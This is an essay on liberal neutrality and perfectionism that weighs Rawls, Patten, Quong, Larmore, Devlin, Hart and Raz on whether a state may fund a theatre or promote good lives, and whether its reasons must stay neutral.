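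Equal treatment needs a baseline too. Suppose public offices close on Sundays, and a Jewish clerk asks for Saturdays off to keep the Sabbath. He is asking for a favour if the baseline is the existing timetable, but if the baseline is a week with no fixed day of rest, his Christian colleagues already have that favour and he is asking for the same. Leyva (2021), in *Le principe de neutralité comme justification des exemptions religieuses* ("The principle of neutrality as a justification for religious exemptions"), contrasts two camps that disagree about such cases. Supporters of "benign neglect" think a neutral state should give no special recognition to any religious or cultural group. Liberal multiculturalists reply that public institutions are not neutral to begin with, so the state has to accommodate groups with different needs.

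What people can do without the state's help depends partly on its laws, which is a reason not to treat a state that does nothing as the natural baseline. If the theatregoers are mostly rich, they can each add €10 to their refund and have their theatre, but if they are poor, they probably can't, partly because of tax and property law.

Patten avoids this problem by assuming that the background distribution of resources is just. When everybody starts with a fair share and lives under the same rules, people with expensive or unpopular tastes have no complaint against the state. But then we cannot tell whether the city is neutral until we know whether its residents' incomes are fair. Patten accepts this and calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that it follows from other values that are not neutral. His version also depends on a theory that measures fairness by people's resources rather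 than by how well their lives go.

The dependence on a theory of justice is less damaging than it looks, because we can judge that incomes are unfair without deciding whether theatre is better than sport. The baseline may therefore require a moral judgement but not an ethical one, in Habermas's sense. Ethical judgement is harder to avoid when deciding which pursuits are comparable. A theatregoer may say that plays are more like libraries and schools than football, and that the city should fund them accordingly. To answer her, the councillors need some idea of what plays are for, much as the legislators who debated same-sex couples needed some idea of what marriage was for.

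### When neutrality costs some people more than others

In the same issue of polar, Stefan Huster, a German legal scholar who defends a neutral liberal order, has an essay subtitled "The transformative power of a liberal order". According to the magazine's editors, he argues that the principle of neutrality applies, but that such an order demands more of some forms of life than of others.

Suppose a father believes that parents should choose their daughter's faith and husband, while his neighbour thinks everyone should find their own way. A law that lets the daughter refuse burdens the father much more than the neighbour, who gives up nothing. For Patten, the state does not owe the father's conception of the good neutrality in this respect. The father would contradict himself if he demanded a fair chance to live by his convictions and also asked the state to deny his daughter the same chance.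 That is a good answer to a father who appeals to fairness, but he may instead say only that his view is true and hers is mistaken, which involves no contradiction. A liberal then has to say openly that the daughter's freedom to run her own life matters more than her father's beliefs about it. I see no way for the state to be neutral on that point. Rawls, too, acknowledged that his theory favours liberal outlooks over others.

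A religious village is a harder case. Nobody is forced to stay, but its common life depends on almost everyone keeping the same holy days, eating together and sending their children to the same school. As the young leave, the remaining villagers find it harder to live as they did, although no one has wronged them. Communitarian critics generalise from such cases and say that the liberal state is biased towards individualists. Kymlicka thinks they misread liberal theory but agrees that they raise important questions about how the state relates to society and culture. The villagers' loss is real, but to prevent it the state would have to make it harder for the young to leave.

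The Jewish clerk's burden is different, because his office can usually rearrange its timetable without taking away anyone's freedom. Huster's admission points to a defect in cases like this one, where the state could help the person affected without burdening others much, but does not. The admission counts against the whole idea of a neutral state only if neutrality means equal effects. Still, defenders of neutrality should not tell the father or the villagers that the liberal order leaves everyone's way of life unchanged.

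### Which decisions does neutrality cover?

Liberals also disagree about whether neutrality applies to all laws or only the most basic ones. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls limits public reason, the practice of defending political decisions with reasons that other citizens can accept, to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Patten says that *Political Liberalism* restricts neutrality to constitutional essentials. On this narrow view, a city that has secured equal rights and fair incomes could apparently fund the theatre because the councillors think plays are good for people. Rawls had been stricter in *A Theory of Justice*, where he allowed general taxes to support the arts only if this helped to sustain just institutions. Otherwise, the people who wanted such goods should pay for them in proportion to how much they benefit.

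The narrow view leaves room for ordinary politics. Basic rights affect a person's whole life, while a council can reverse a budget the following year. But the theatregoers are outnumbered by more than two to one and may lose every year. If making them pay for other people's pleasures is unfair, it is still unfair when the constitution is unaffected.

Patten applies neutrality to all policies but treats it as a weighty reason rather than an absolute rule. Other considerations can outweigh it, though less easily when religion, sexuality, family, culture or art is at stake. A small subsidy that saved opera from disappearing might be justified on balance, though he thinks it would still be slightly unfair. This approach seems better than drawing a sharp line between constitutional and ordinary questions, but it gives less guidance, because two councillors who both accept it could weigh the same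 subsidy differently.

Another dispute is whether neutrality restricts only coercion. A ban on plays is coercive, and a grant to a theatre forces nobody to attend. But sports players have to pay the tax that funds the grant, so the contrast is weaker than it first appears. (Whether a state may use subsidies to encourage better lives is a question for perfectionists.)

Patten compares schools with a fire brigade, which protects a synagogue as it would any other building, without favouring any religion. A common school can likewise teach knowledge and skills that are useful in many ways of life. He concedes that schools are a less pure example of neutrality, and rightly, because teachers spend years with children and have to choose which books to read and which history to tell.

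Official speech need not coerce anyone or cost anything. Suppose the mayor says that people who never go to the theatre lead stunted lives. If neutrality is only about coercion, she has not violated it. But Gerald Gaus, in an essay also called *Liberal Neutrality*, notes that theorists have applied neutrality to the aims of legislators, to the proper functions of the state and to whether the state may "take a stand" at all, which the mayor has done. Patten's discussion of marriage suggests why this can matter. He argues that when a state lets opposite-sex couples marry but not same-sex couples, part of the harm is the message that gay and lesbian citizens are not full members of the community. An official can send such a message without passing a law. The mayor's remark about theatre is rude and probably does little harm, but if she had said the same about Muslims, they would have good reason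 to wonder whether the city regarded them as equals.

*The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2004) proposes deciding one question at a time where the state should be neutral. It argues that neutrality towards all conceptions of the good is unsustainable as a very abstract principle, but that governments do sometimes go wrong by taking a position on a question they would have done better to leave alone. The classic example is which religion, if any, is true. This proposal is modest and sensible, but it means that liberals can't object to the theatre grant merely because it isn't neutral. They have to explain why the value of theatre is a question a city council should leave alone.

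## What reasons are there for the state to stay neutral?

Suppose the council pays for the theatre because its members believe that a life with plays is better than one without. Liberals might object that the councillors cannot know this, or that even if they are right, a public body should not act on the belief. Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote good ways of life because they are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, opposition to it often rests on doubts about whether any way of living is better than another. But the most influential recent critics of perfectionism do not rely on such doubts. Liberals have used five main arguments, which differ a good deal in how much state action they would rule out.

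### Scepticism about the good

The sceptic argues as follows.

1. The state should act on a claim only if somebody has good grounds for believing it.
2. Nobody has good grounds for believing that one way of life is better than another.
3. So the state should not act on the belief that one way of life is better than another.

A thoroughgoing sceptic cannot recommend neutrality, because neutrality is itself a claim about how a state ought to behave. Sceptics usually point out that people have argued about the good life for thousands of years and that no experiment can settle the matter. But people have argued about justice for just as long, and no experiment can show whether the rich owe the poor a share of their income. If lasting disagreement means that nobody knows whether plays improve a life, it also means that nobody knows whether the state should respect its citizens' choices.

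A sceptic could try to doubt only claims about the good. Habermas's distinction between moral and ethical questions does not support this, because he concluded only that ethical reasons do not bind everyone, not that nobody knows anything about the good. Selective doubt is also hard to believe, since most of us are surer that years of loneliness are bad for a person than about the right rate of inheritance tax.

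Scepticism is also a hard reason for believers to accept. If the state should stay neutral because nobody knows whether God wants us to pray, a devout citizen has to give up her certainty before she can support neutrality. Rawls wanted to avoid asking this of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, some critics think he had to ask it anyway, because leaving your beliefs out of politics makes sense only if you doubt them. Rawls's defenders reply that a court may not force spouses to testify against each other, even though their evidence might be true and relevant, because we care about other things besides the truth. A believer could likewise keep her religion out of lawmaking for her neighbours' sake, without doubting it. That seems right, but the case for neutrality then has to explain what she owes her neighbours, which scepticism doesn't do.

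### Endorsement

Kymlicka and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argue from what makes a life good for the person living it.

1. The point of promoting a way of life is to make people's lives better.
2. Nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it, meaning that she thinks it worth doing.
3. People whom the state pushes into a way of life they reject do not endorse it.
4. So the state cannot make their lives better by pushing them into it.

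Dworkin contrasted two views of endorsement. On the *additive* view, a life can be good without the approval of the person living it, but that approval makes it better. On the *constitutive* view, which Dworkin held, nothing adds value to a person's life unless that person approves of it. Kymlicka's example of prayer shows why this view is attractive. The state can make a man go to church and kneel, but if he thinks nobody is listening, he isn't doing what believers value. Kymlicka still thinks we can be wrong about what is worth doing, even when we endorse it, and that this is why we need the freedom to examine our beliefs and change them.

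Prayer is a favourable example, because so much of its value lies in the attitude of the person praying. But a girl whose parents make her practise the piano may hate it at twelve and be grateful at thirty. Dworkin could accept this, since he allowed that brief compulsion might improve a life if the person later endorsed the result, provided the method left her able to think critically about it. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall, the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, who defends a version of Rawls's theory, imagines a government that hypnotises its citizens so that they never even consider bad options, such as watching Michael Bay's films. Quong's target is the perfectionist philosopher Joseph Raz, but the example also shows why Dworkin needed his proviso. The citizens would presumably endorse the films they did watch, though only because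 the government had tampered with their judgement.

The endorsement argument is weaker when the state wants to prevent a bad life rather than produce a good one. If the state stops a gambler from losing his flat, he benefits from having a home whether or not he endorses the intervention. The argument also has little bearing on the theatre grant, because the grant forces nobody to attend, and residents who buy a cheap ticket and enjoy the play endorse what they are doing. It therefore gives the state a strong reason not to make people live by an ideal they reject, but hardly any reason to be neutral about theatres and parks. Kymlicka had a separate worry about subsidies, that if officials decided which ways of life deserved support, minorities would have to defend theirs in terms that the majority already understood. He preferred to leave such judgements to discussion outside the state.

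### Reasonable disagreement and legitimacy

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) starts from disagreement instead of doubt. He says it is a basic feature of democracy that citizens hold many conflicting but reasonable *comprehensive doctrines*, meaning religious, philosophical or moral views about life as a whole. He thinks free institutions normally produce this variety because of the *burdens of judgment*, the ordinary difficulties that lead competent and honest people to different conclusions. The evidence may be complicated. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Most concepts are vague at the edges, there are often good reasons on both sides, and no society has room for everything worth having. One councillor may have grown up above a theatre, while another had a football coach who kept him out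 of prison. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the grant, without either being stupid or selfish.

This alone does not tell the council what to do. Rawls joins it to a principle about when political power is legitimate.

1. Reasonable citizens will go on disagreeing about the good life.
2. Political power is coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to all citizens together.
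3. Its use is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, in the light of ideals acceptable to their common reason.
4. Citizens cannot reasonably be expected to endorse a constitution that rests on a view of the good life which they reasonably reject.
5. So the state's constitution may not rest on such a view.

Rawls meant the principle of legitimacy only for the most basic political questions, but Quong and others apply similar principles to ordinary laws. This premise needs the most defence. Its defenders must explain why, if the councillors are right about plays and the football players are honestly mistaken, the council should still need reasons that the football players could accept.

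Charles Larmore, an American philosopher whose liberalism is similar to Rawls's, argues that the state should stay neutral out of respect for people. In his view, people can think and act for reasons, and if we make them obey a rule by threats alone, we ignore that capacity and treat them merely as objects of coercion. To respect them, we have to use political principles that we can justify to them as well as to ourselves.

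In a 1987 essay, Nagel defended neutrality by appealing to objectivity. When I defend a law by saying that my religion is true, someone outside my faith sees only that I believe it. Nagel thought that to justify coercion, I needed grounds that I could present to other people and that they could assess as I do. But if my grounds are good enough for me to believe something, it is unclear why they should stop counting when I look at myself from the outside. Nagel later gave up this argument.

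Larmore's appeal to respect is more promising, but perfectionists can make it too. A councillor might explain to a football player why she thinks plays enrich a life and invite him to disagree. She would then be treating him as somebody who can respond to reasons, arguably more than a colleague who keeps her views to herself does. He can change his opinions, so she can respect him without respecting all of them.

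The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that a state which denigrates a doctrine puts those who hold it at a disadvantage. This is convincing about a Catholic's faith, but less so about a man's preference for football on Saturdays, which he could lose without feeling that he had become someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism points out that an argument from identity does not protect beliefs that are peripheral to a person's life.

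It is also hard to say which doctrines deserve this respect. If a doctrine deserves it only when its holders keep testing their beliefs against new evidence, many popular views of life fail, and the state could discourage them without disrespecting anyone. Nussbaum sets a much lower standard and includes any doctrine that comes from a person's effort to find meaning, even astrology. Her standard gives neutrality the wide scope that liberals usually want, but it doesn't fit Larmore's view that people deserve respect because they can respond to reasons.

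Larmore's argument also covers only coercion. If the council paid for its theatre from a lottery, nobody would have to contribute, and the sports players could hardly complain of threats. They might still think it unfair to spend all the money on plays. Some of Rawls's followers therefore defend neutrality on other grounds. Quong appeals to justice, because he thinks the terms of public life would be unfair if they rested on a doctrine that some reasonable citizens reject. Others appeal to a kind of civic friendship between people who justify their laws to one another. These arguments apply even where the state coerces nobody, but critics can deny that fairness or friendship requires so much restraint.

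I think respect gives the state a strong reason not to take sides between religions, but a weaker reason to stay neutral between tastes and pastimes, which is where most disputes about cultural spending arise.

### The fact of oppression

Rawls also argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep all of a society's members agreed on one comprehensive doctrine. He called this the "fact of oppression".

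1. Under free institutions, people come to hold different comprehensive doctrines.
2. So a state can preserve agreement on one doctrine only by oppressing those who leave it.
3. Such oppression is wrong.
4. So the state should not try to unite its citizens around one doctrine.

Rawls thought Catholic Europe needed the Inquisition to preserve a shared faith, so he did not regard it as an accident of medieval history. He thought a society united around Kant's or Mill's liberalism would need the same sort of sanctions. His argument is therefore an objection to liberals who want everyone to value independence as much as they do.

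Rawls thought citizens could agree on political principles without force. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, printed with the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that religions based on church authority or a sacred text, except fundamentalist ones, can support constitutional democracy even though they are not liberal themselves. He gave the example of Catholicism, whose followers could accept religious freedom and remain Catholics after the reforms of the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s.

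The history makes the claim about oppression plausible, at least for large societies over several generations. But most perfectionists do not want the policies the argument rules out. A council can subsidise plays for a century without expecting everyone to attend or punishing anyone who stays at home. To extend the argument to the theatre grant, a liberal would have to show that mild encouragement tends to grow into something worse. A council that set out to change people's lives might be tempted to try harder if encouragement failed, but this would need separate evidence. The perfectionist George Sher argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the abuse of state power.

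### Equal status and paternalism

Quong's argument against perfectionism concerns the attitude of officials towards the citizens they want to help.

1. An official acts paternalistically if she tries to benefit people partly because she thinks they would choose badly for themselves.
2. Paternalism towards competent adults is presumptively wrong, because it is inconsistent with their status as free and equal persons.
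3. When citizens have fair shares of rights and resources, the state rarely has a reason to promote good lives except that it expects citizens to choose badly.
4. So policies that promote good lives are nearly always paternalistic and presumptively wrong.

On this definition, paternalism need not involve force. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, retells Quong's example of a man who has a conference paper to finish. His girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it that day, because she thinks he will otherwise give in to the temptation to watch football. Quong counts this as paternalistic, and he would say the same of a council that funded plays because it expected residents to waste their €10 refunds. In both cases, somebody doubts other adults' ability to run their own lives. Quong thinks a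 strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong of paternalism, and that the wrong does not arise with young children.

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, objects that a state that offers subsidies judges what people are disposed to do, not what they are capable of, as a shopkeeper does when setting prices. Billingham replies that Quong's idea of a capacity already includes such dispositions. It is paternalistic to change people's incentives for their own good because you expect them to decide badly otherwise. The shopkeeper isn't acting paternalistically because she sets her prices for her own benefit.

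Quong allows an exception for *public goods*, which markets undersupply even when every buyer behaves sensibly. The state can provide these without implying that anyone chose badly. But he thinks the exception rarely covers the things perfectionists want to fund, because theatres, galleries and even parks can turn away people who haven't paid.

The premise that the state rarely has any other reason is doubtful. If the council funds the theatre to help the 30,000 residents who already want one, it is not acting on a low opinion of their judgement. The sports players may complain that they are paying for other people's pleasures, but that is a complaint about unfair treatment, not paternalism. Or the councillors may want to preserve an art form for people not yet born, who cannot make good or bad use of a refund. Two councillors could vote for the same grant, one for such a reason and the other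 because she thinks football players don't know what is good for them. On Quong's definition, only the second acts paternalistically.

Quong also objects that subsidies are manipulative, drawing on an account by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A subsidy comes with a tax, so the state takes money that citizens could have spent as they liked and uses it to make one option cheaper. Citizens would have preferred to keep the money, so Quong argues that the state subjects their will to its own. Billingham points out that this assumes they had a just claim to the money. If Raz is right that we owe one another an adequate range of worthwhile options, the tax only collects what people already owed. The dispute therefore depends on which starting point counts as fair, as did the disputes about neutral effects.

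Quong also argues that when a doctor at the scene of an accident starts giving orders, the other bystanders must obey, because this is the best way to fulfil a duty they already have towards the injured. He contrasts the doctor with an aunt who knows that you would be better off learning chess than watching repeats of your favourite sitcom. She has no authority to make you learn chess, because you don't owe your evenings to her or anyone else. This seems to me more persuasive than the argument about motives, because it explains why being right about the good life does not entitle anyone to command, whatever they think of the people they are commanding. It is less effective against a subsidy, which commands people only to pay a tax.

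### Is justice any less disputed?

People disagree about justice too, and the burdens of judgment explain that disagreement just as well. Evidence about taxation is complicated, and people who have been poor often weigh it differently from people who have not. If the state may not act on a view of the good because reasonable people reject it, it seems that it may not act on a view of justice for the same reason. Philosophers call this the *asymmetry objection*, because liberals such as Rawls appear to treat two similar disagreements differently for no good reason. Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, argue that it applies to anyone who defends a substantive, disputed theory of justice and also wants to keep disputed views of the good out of policy.

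Quong rejects the possible reply that reasonable people do not really disagree about justice, or disagree about it less. He thinks there are several reasonable positions on abortion, which he regards as a question of justice, whereas hardly anybody disputes that very heavy drinking is bad for you.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus accepted that the two cases are alike but drew the opposite conclusion, that the state may not enforce disputed views of justice either. Quong objects that this would leave almost nothing to enforce. Everyone may agree that each person should have a fair share, but people disagree about how much that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes Gaus's answer. On many matters, most people would rather have an imperfect rule than none, so they have reason to accept some rules that are not their favourites. This argument may justify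 property law, since life without any would be miserable. It is less likely to justify an ambitious welfare state, because some citizens would rather have no welfare state than the one proposed.

Quong's own reply is to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In a *foundational* disagreement, people share no premises that could settle the matter. For example, Mike thinks recreational drug use is wrong because God forbids it, while Sara is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only how we treat other people. In a *justificatory* disagreement, people share standards but draw different conclusions from them. For example, Sara and Tony disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She gives priority to equality of opportunity and he gives it to religious freedom, but each can see that the other is appealing to a real political value. If Tony's side wins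 a fair vote, Sara can accept the law as reasonable, though not the best, whereas she could not accept a law based on Mike's theology as reasonable.

Quong claims that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory, while disagreements about the good life are usually foundational or at least could be. He gets the first half from his definition of reasonable people, who all accept that they are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. They therefore share a standard for arguing about justice, but not one for arguing about God. As he explained to Marshall, he wants to know which laws such citizens could justify to one another in a well-ordered liberal society. He is not trying to justify liberalism to everyone in actual societies, some of whom hold repugnant views.

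Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much common ground Tony and Sara need for their dispute to count as justificatory. Suppose Alice thinks that privacy at work is an important political value and Rob denies that it is a value at all. If sharing the values of freedom, equality and fairness is enough, Alice and Rob's dispute is justificatory. But then a law that protects privacy at work rests on a value Rob rejects, and it is unclear why he should find it easier to accept than a law based on Mike's religion. If each side must instead accept every value the other invokes, many ordinary disputes about justice become foundational, and Quong would have to say either that one party is unreasonable or that the state may not act.

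Quong could require only that citizens give every relevant political value some plausible weight. However, people often care most about the weights. Many opponents in the abortion debate agree that a woman's control of her body and the life of a foetus both matter, but disagree about which matters more. Asking the losing side to accept the winners' weighting means asking them to accept what they have been fighting against.

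Perfectionists can also use the test of plausibility. The philosopher Joseph Chan describes John, who is wise and upright, with a talent for music and philosophy, a good family and a few very good friends, and Mark, a drug addict who spends all his time chasing the next high. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John's way of life is more worthwhile. Quong might say that people agree about this for different reasons, since a utilitarian would mention Mark's lost happiness and a Muslim would mention the Quran. But Fowler and Stemplowska point out that people also accept liberal justice for different reasons, and Rawls was happy with that. They add that most of us are confident in our judgement about John and Mark without deriving it from any larger theory.

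They find the same problem in arguments about the American constitution, where people can share a framework and still not recognise each other's arguments as reasons. All sides share a text and agree that it stops the government from banning newspapers. But a strict originalist, who thinks judges should read the text as literally as possible, regards moral arguments about its meaning as irrelevant, while a follower of Dworkin thinks judges cannot interpret the text properly without such arguments.

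Other critics doubt Quong's starting point. Edward (2018), in *The asymmetry objection to political liberalism*, argues that Quong's defence depends on a premise he has not adequately supported. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further, arguing that people can reasonably reject even the commitment to reciprocity on which liberal legitimacy rests. Quong can fairly reply that every moral argument starts somewhere, and that we cannot justify morality itself to someone who rejects all of it. But Billingham observes that a perfectionist could also build some judgements about the good life into her definition of a reasonable citizen, and then claim that her laws are acceptable to all reasonable people. He finds no reason in Quong's arguments to prefer Quong's definition to hers.

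A simpler defence of the asymmetry is that society needs common rules about justice but can manage without a common view of the good. Two neighbours need a rule to settle who owns a field, but one can go to the theatre while the other plays football. Fowler and Stemplowska accept that crime and property require common rules, but deny that healthcare and education do. A state could leave these to private arrangements, yet most liberals think justice requires the state to provide them.

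Quong's distinction is real and useful, but it does not separate justice from the good life. It supports a rule against forcing people to live by premises they do not share at all. Under that rule, Sara could not be forced to live by Mike's theology, but the council could still act on judgements about the good that nearly everybody shares. The rule would also make some disputed laws about justice harder to defend than liberals usually admit.

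### Does the principle pass its own test?

*Public justification* is the requirement that political power be defended by reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. In *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002), Steven Wall worries that this requirement fails its own test, because it is itself a moral principle for politics and reasonable people dispute it.

Some defenders reply that the requirement of public justification does not have to pass its own test. A philosopher who says that coercive laws need public justification coerces nobody and only states a condition that coercion has to meet. Sameer Bajaj has defended this reply, and Gaus argued similarly that the requirement is a claim about justification, not one of the rules that need justifying. But the requirement has practical effects. If a majority wants to fund religious schools and the constitutional court blocks the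 law because it lacks a public justification, the majority does not get its schools because of a principle it may reasonably reject. Saying that this needs no defence because it only prevents the state from acting assumes that inaction is the safe option, which many perfectionists deny.

Others try to show that the requirement passes its own test. They can point to an ideal that everyone shares, such as respect for persons. Wall replies that an ideal vague enough for everyone to share may not imply a requirement of public justification, and that any ideal which clearly implies one is not shared by everyone. The difficulty with Larmore's argument supports this, since liberals and perfectionists both believe in respect but disagree about what it demands. Another possibility is that each citizen accepts the requirement for her own reasons, religious or otherwise. This works if we count as reasonable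 only those who accept the requirement, but then it is true by definition. The philosopher David Estlund shows that a principle needs more support than the approval it requires. We could equally say that moral principles are valid only when a man called Albert endorses them, and Albert might endorse that one.

Estlund concludes that defenders have to claim the requirement is *true*, not just acceptable to reasonable people. This seems the best answer, although it gives up some of what attracted Rawls to the idea, since he wanted political principles that did not depend on any disputed claim to moral truth. If Estlund is right, liberals have to defend one such claim and can be neutral only about others.

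The objection is hardest on liberals such as Gaus, who let citizens reject a law for almost any intelligible reason of their own. Billingham's *Convergence Liberalism and the Problem of Disagreement Concerning Public Justification* sets out a dilemma for them. If they exempt the requirement of public justification from its own test, they impose a disputed moral standard, which is what they accuse others of doing. If they apply the test, few if any laws survive, because somebody can object to the standard behind each of them. One might answer that citizens usually support a law because it reduces crime or pays for hospitals, and seldom because it is publicly justified, so a dispute about the requirement rarely affects their reasons. That makes the problem less frequent, but does not help when a court or parliament actually relies on the requirement.

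Public justification may still be a good idea, but its defenders are taking part in moral disagreement like everyone else, and they need arguments for it that some reasonable people will reject.

### Who has to abstain?

Scepticism would silence more people than any of the other four arguments. If nobody has good grounds for preferring one way of life to another, then a philosopher has nothing to teach about it and a newspaper columnist is only reporting her tastes. Scepticism is the closest of the five to the attitude that Jaeggi attacks, but the argument for it is poor and Habermas did not use it.

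The arguments from endorsement and oppression restrict only the state. The endorsement argument even gives other people a reason to argue for what they value, because someone who has never heard a good case for reading novels is unlikely to think it worthwhile. Rawls's worry about oppression does not apply to sermons or essays, as long as the audience is free to leave.

Rawls extended the argument from legitimacy to public life. He applied his restraint to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss fundamental political questions, and he thought that citizens should ideally vote as if they were legislators. They may use religious arguments if they eventually add reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. He insisted that this is a moral duty and not a legal one, since a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. He exempted the media and what he called the background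 culture, which includes churches and universities. For example, a bishop may preach that marriage is for life, but if he runs for parliament and wants a constitutional ban on divorce, he must also offer reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept.

Rawls held that public reason should not criticise any comprehensive doctrine that is compatible with democracy. A philosopher who wants to justify a constitution in Rawls's way must therefore do so without saying how people should live, but can still take up that question in other work, such as a book about friendship.

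Quong's argument is the hardest to classify, because the man with the unfinished paper is dealing with his girlfriend, not the state, and private people can be paternalistic too. But his girlfriend would not have been paternalistic if she had simply told him why she thought the paper mattered more than the match, because she would have been relying on his judgement. A philosopher who argues that a certain kind of family is suffocating also relies on her readers' judgement. Quong's argument gives her a reason not to manage their lives, but no reason to keep her opinion to herself.

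## Can a state promote good lives without dictating how to live?

The bluntest way for a state to improve how people live is to punish them for living badly. In the 1950s English law still treated sex between men as a crime, even in private. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop doing so, because some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business". Two years later Patrick Devlin, a High Court judge, attacked this reasoning in a lecture to the British Academy, and H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, answered him. Both were arguing about criminal punishment, but most perfectionists today prefer grants, taxes and persuasion, and they have to show that these leave people free in a way that prison does not.

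### Devlin's case for enforcing morals

The Wolfenden committee wanted the criminal law to keep order and decency, protect people from offence and injury, and prevent exploitation. Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, replied that English law had always done more. If a man kills a friend who has begged him to, he is a danger to nobody else, but the law still calls it murder. Devlin thought this could only be because the law enforces a moral principle, the sanctity of human life, and he defended its right to do so.

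1. A society consists of people who share ideas about how to behave and how to live.
2. If they stop sharing a morality, the society falls apart, so it needs one as much as it needs a government.
3. A society may use the law to protect what it needs in order to exist.
4. So it may use the law against immorality, as it does against treason.

Devlin concluded that nobody can fix the limits of the state's power to legislate against immorality in advance. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but if half the population did the same, the country would be in trouble, and legislators cannot work out from theory at what number to step in.

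Devlin used an imaginary jury to determine what a society considers immoral. A practice counts as immoral for the law's purposes if any twelve people would probably all condemn it after discussing it, even if they had no arguments against it. He thought such judgements came from common sense and feeling, and that deep, genuine disgust was a good sign that a society was near the limit of what it could tolerate.

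He also advised legislators to allow as much freedom as the society can survive, to respect privacy where possible and to act slowly, because indignation may fade within a generation. But this advice gives the individual no right against legislators. Devlin took no position on the committee's recommendations. Yet he said that if the English, thinking calmly, found homosexuality "so abominable that its mere presence is an offence", he did not see how anyone could deny them the right to eradicate it.

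This argument doesn't require the society's morality to be correct. Devlin said that a non-Christian in England must accept monogamy because society has adopted it, "rightly or wrongly". A society united in contempt for a harmless minority could defend laws against that minority in the same way.

### Hart's reply

Hart (1963), in *Law, liberty and morality*, answered both Devlin and the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who had held a similar view. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, explains that Hart distinguished *positive morality*, the morality a group shares, from *critical morality*, the principles we use to judge social institutions, including that shared morality. English people's disapproval was part of their positive morality, but whether it justified imprisoning anyone was a question for critical morality. Imprisonment needed a good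 justification because punishment deliberately makes people suffer. Hart thought these laws also hurt men who obeyed them, since suppressing sexual desires does far more damage to a life than refraining from theft.

Devlin's second premise is ambiguous. It may mean that a society is identical to the morality its members share. Hart found this implausible, because any change in that morality, such as a new attitude to divorce, would then end one society and begin another. The premise may instead be a prediction that societies collapse when people abandon the accepted morality. This needs evidence, and Hart doubted that anyone could find it. Parliament decriminalised private sex between adult men in 1967, and English society did not collapse. A follower of Devlin could reply that the public had already become more tolerant, so the law no longer protected a shared conviction. But this concedes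 Hart's point, because the society had survived the weakening of that conviction.

Defenders of enforcement can still argue that a majority may protect its moral environment because its members value it, whether or not society would otherwise collapse. They then have to explain why valuing it justifies sending someone to prison.

John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, but Hart also allowed some paternalism. He thought the law forbids killing by consent in order to protect would-be victims from themselves, much as it restricts narcotics. He also allowed the law to prevent serious public offence. He thought it punishes a bigamist because the second wedding ceremony outrages other people, not because his private life is immoral. These additions make it harder to say where the law has to stop. If it may protect a man's health from his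 own choices, a critic can ask why it may not also protect his character. *Devlin Was Right*, a later defence, takes the central issue to be whether any principled line separates the reasons that can justify coercion from those that cannot.

### Raz on freedom and worthwhile options

Devlin asked whether a practice threatened society, and Hart asked mainly whether it harmed or offended anyone. A perfectionist also asks whether it is good for the people who take part in it. Joseph Raz, a liberal who taught at Oxford and died in 2022, asked this too. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, his former student Wall credits him with combining liberalism with perfectionism, which people had usually seen as its opponent.

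In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no real control over his life. Raz concludes that autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. He also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. Opening another casino in a town that already has forty gives residents one more option but does not improve their lives. So the state has a reason to supply good options and no similar reason to preserve bad ones.

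Concern for autonomy also counts against coercion. Imprisoning a man for gambling keeps him out of the casino, but it also deprives him of his job, the company of his friends and most of what he might have done instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz held that only the prevention of harm can justify coercion but, unlike Mill, he included harm that people do to themselves.

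This argument is much stronger against prison than against a €20 fine, which leaves almost all of the gambler's other options open. The philosopher Thomas Hurka similarly points out that when the state bans one worthless activity, people can still choose among many good ones. Raz's view therefore does not rule out every penalty for a bad way of life, and most perfectionists accept that the state may occasionally use coercion for people's own good.

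Gentle methods also don't protect people from a government that is wrong about what is good. If an English government in 1959 had shared the opinions of Devlin's jury but refused to imprison anyone for homosexuality, it could still have paid for posters warning young men against it and given housing grants only to married couples. Gay men would have been far better off than in prison, but the government would still have made their lives worse while trying to improve them. A perfectionist can rightly say that the policy fails by perfectionism's own standard, because it promotes something that isn't good, but the officials would not have known that.

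### How much must the state know about the good?

Some perfectionists try to reduce this danger by limiting what the state claims to know. Others argue that liberals have never justified keeping judgements about good lives out of politics. George Sher's *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) rejects the idea that perfectionist reasons are inadmissible in principle. Steven Wall's *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998) argues that defenders of neutrality put too much weight on agreement and too little on other goods.

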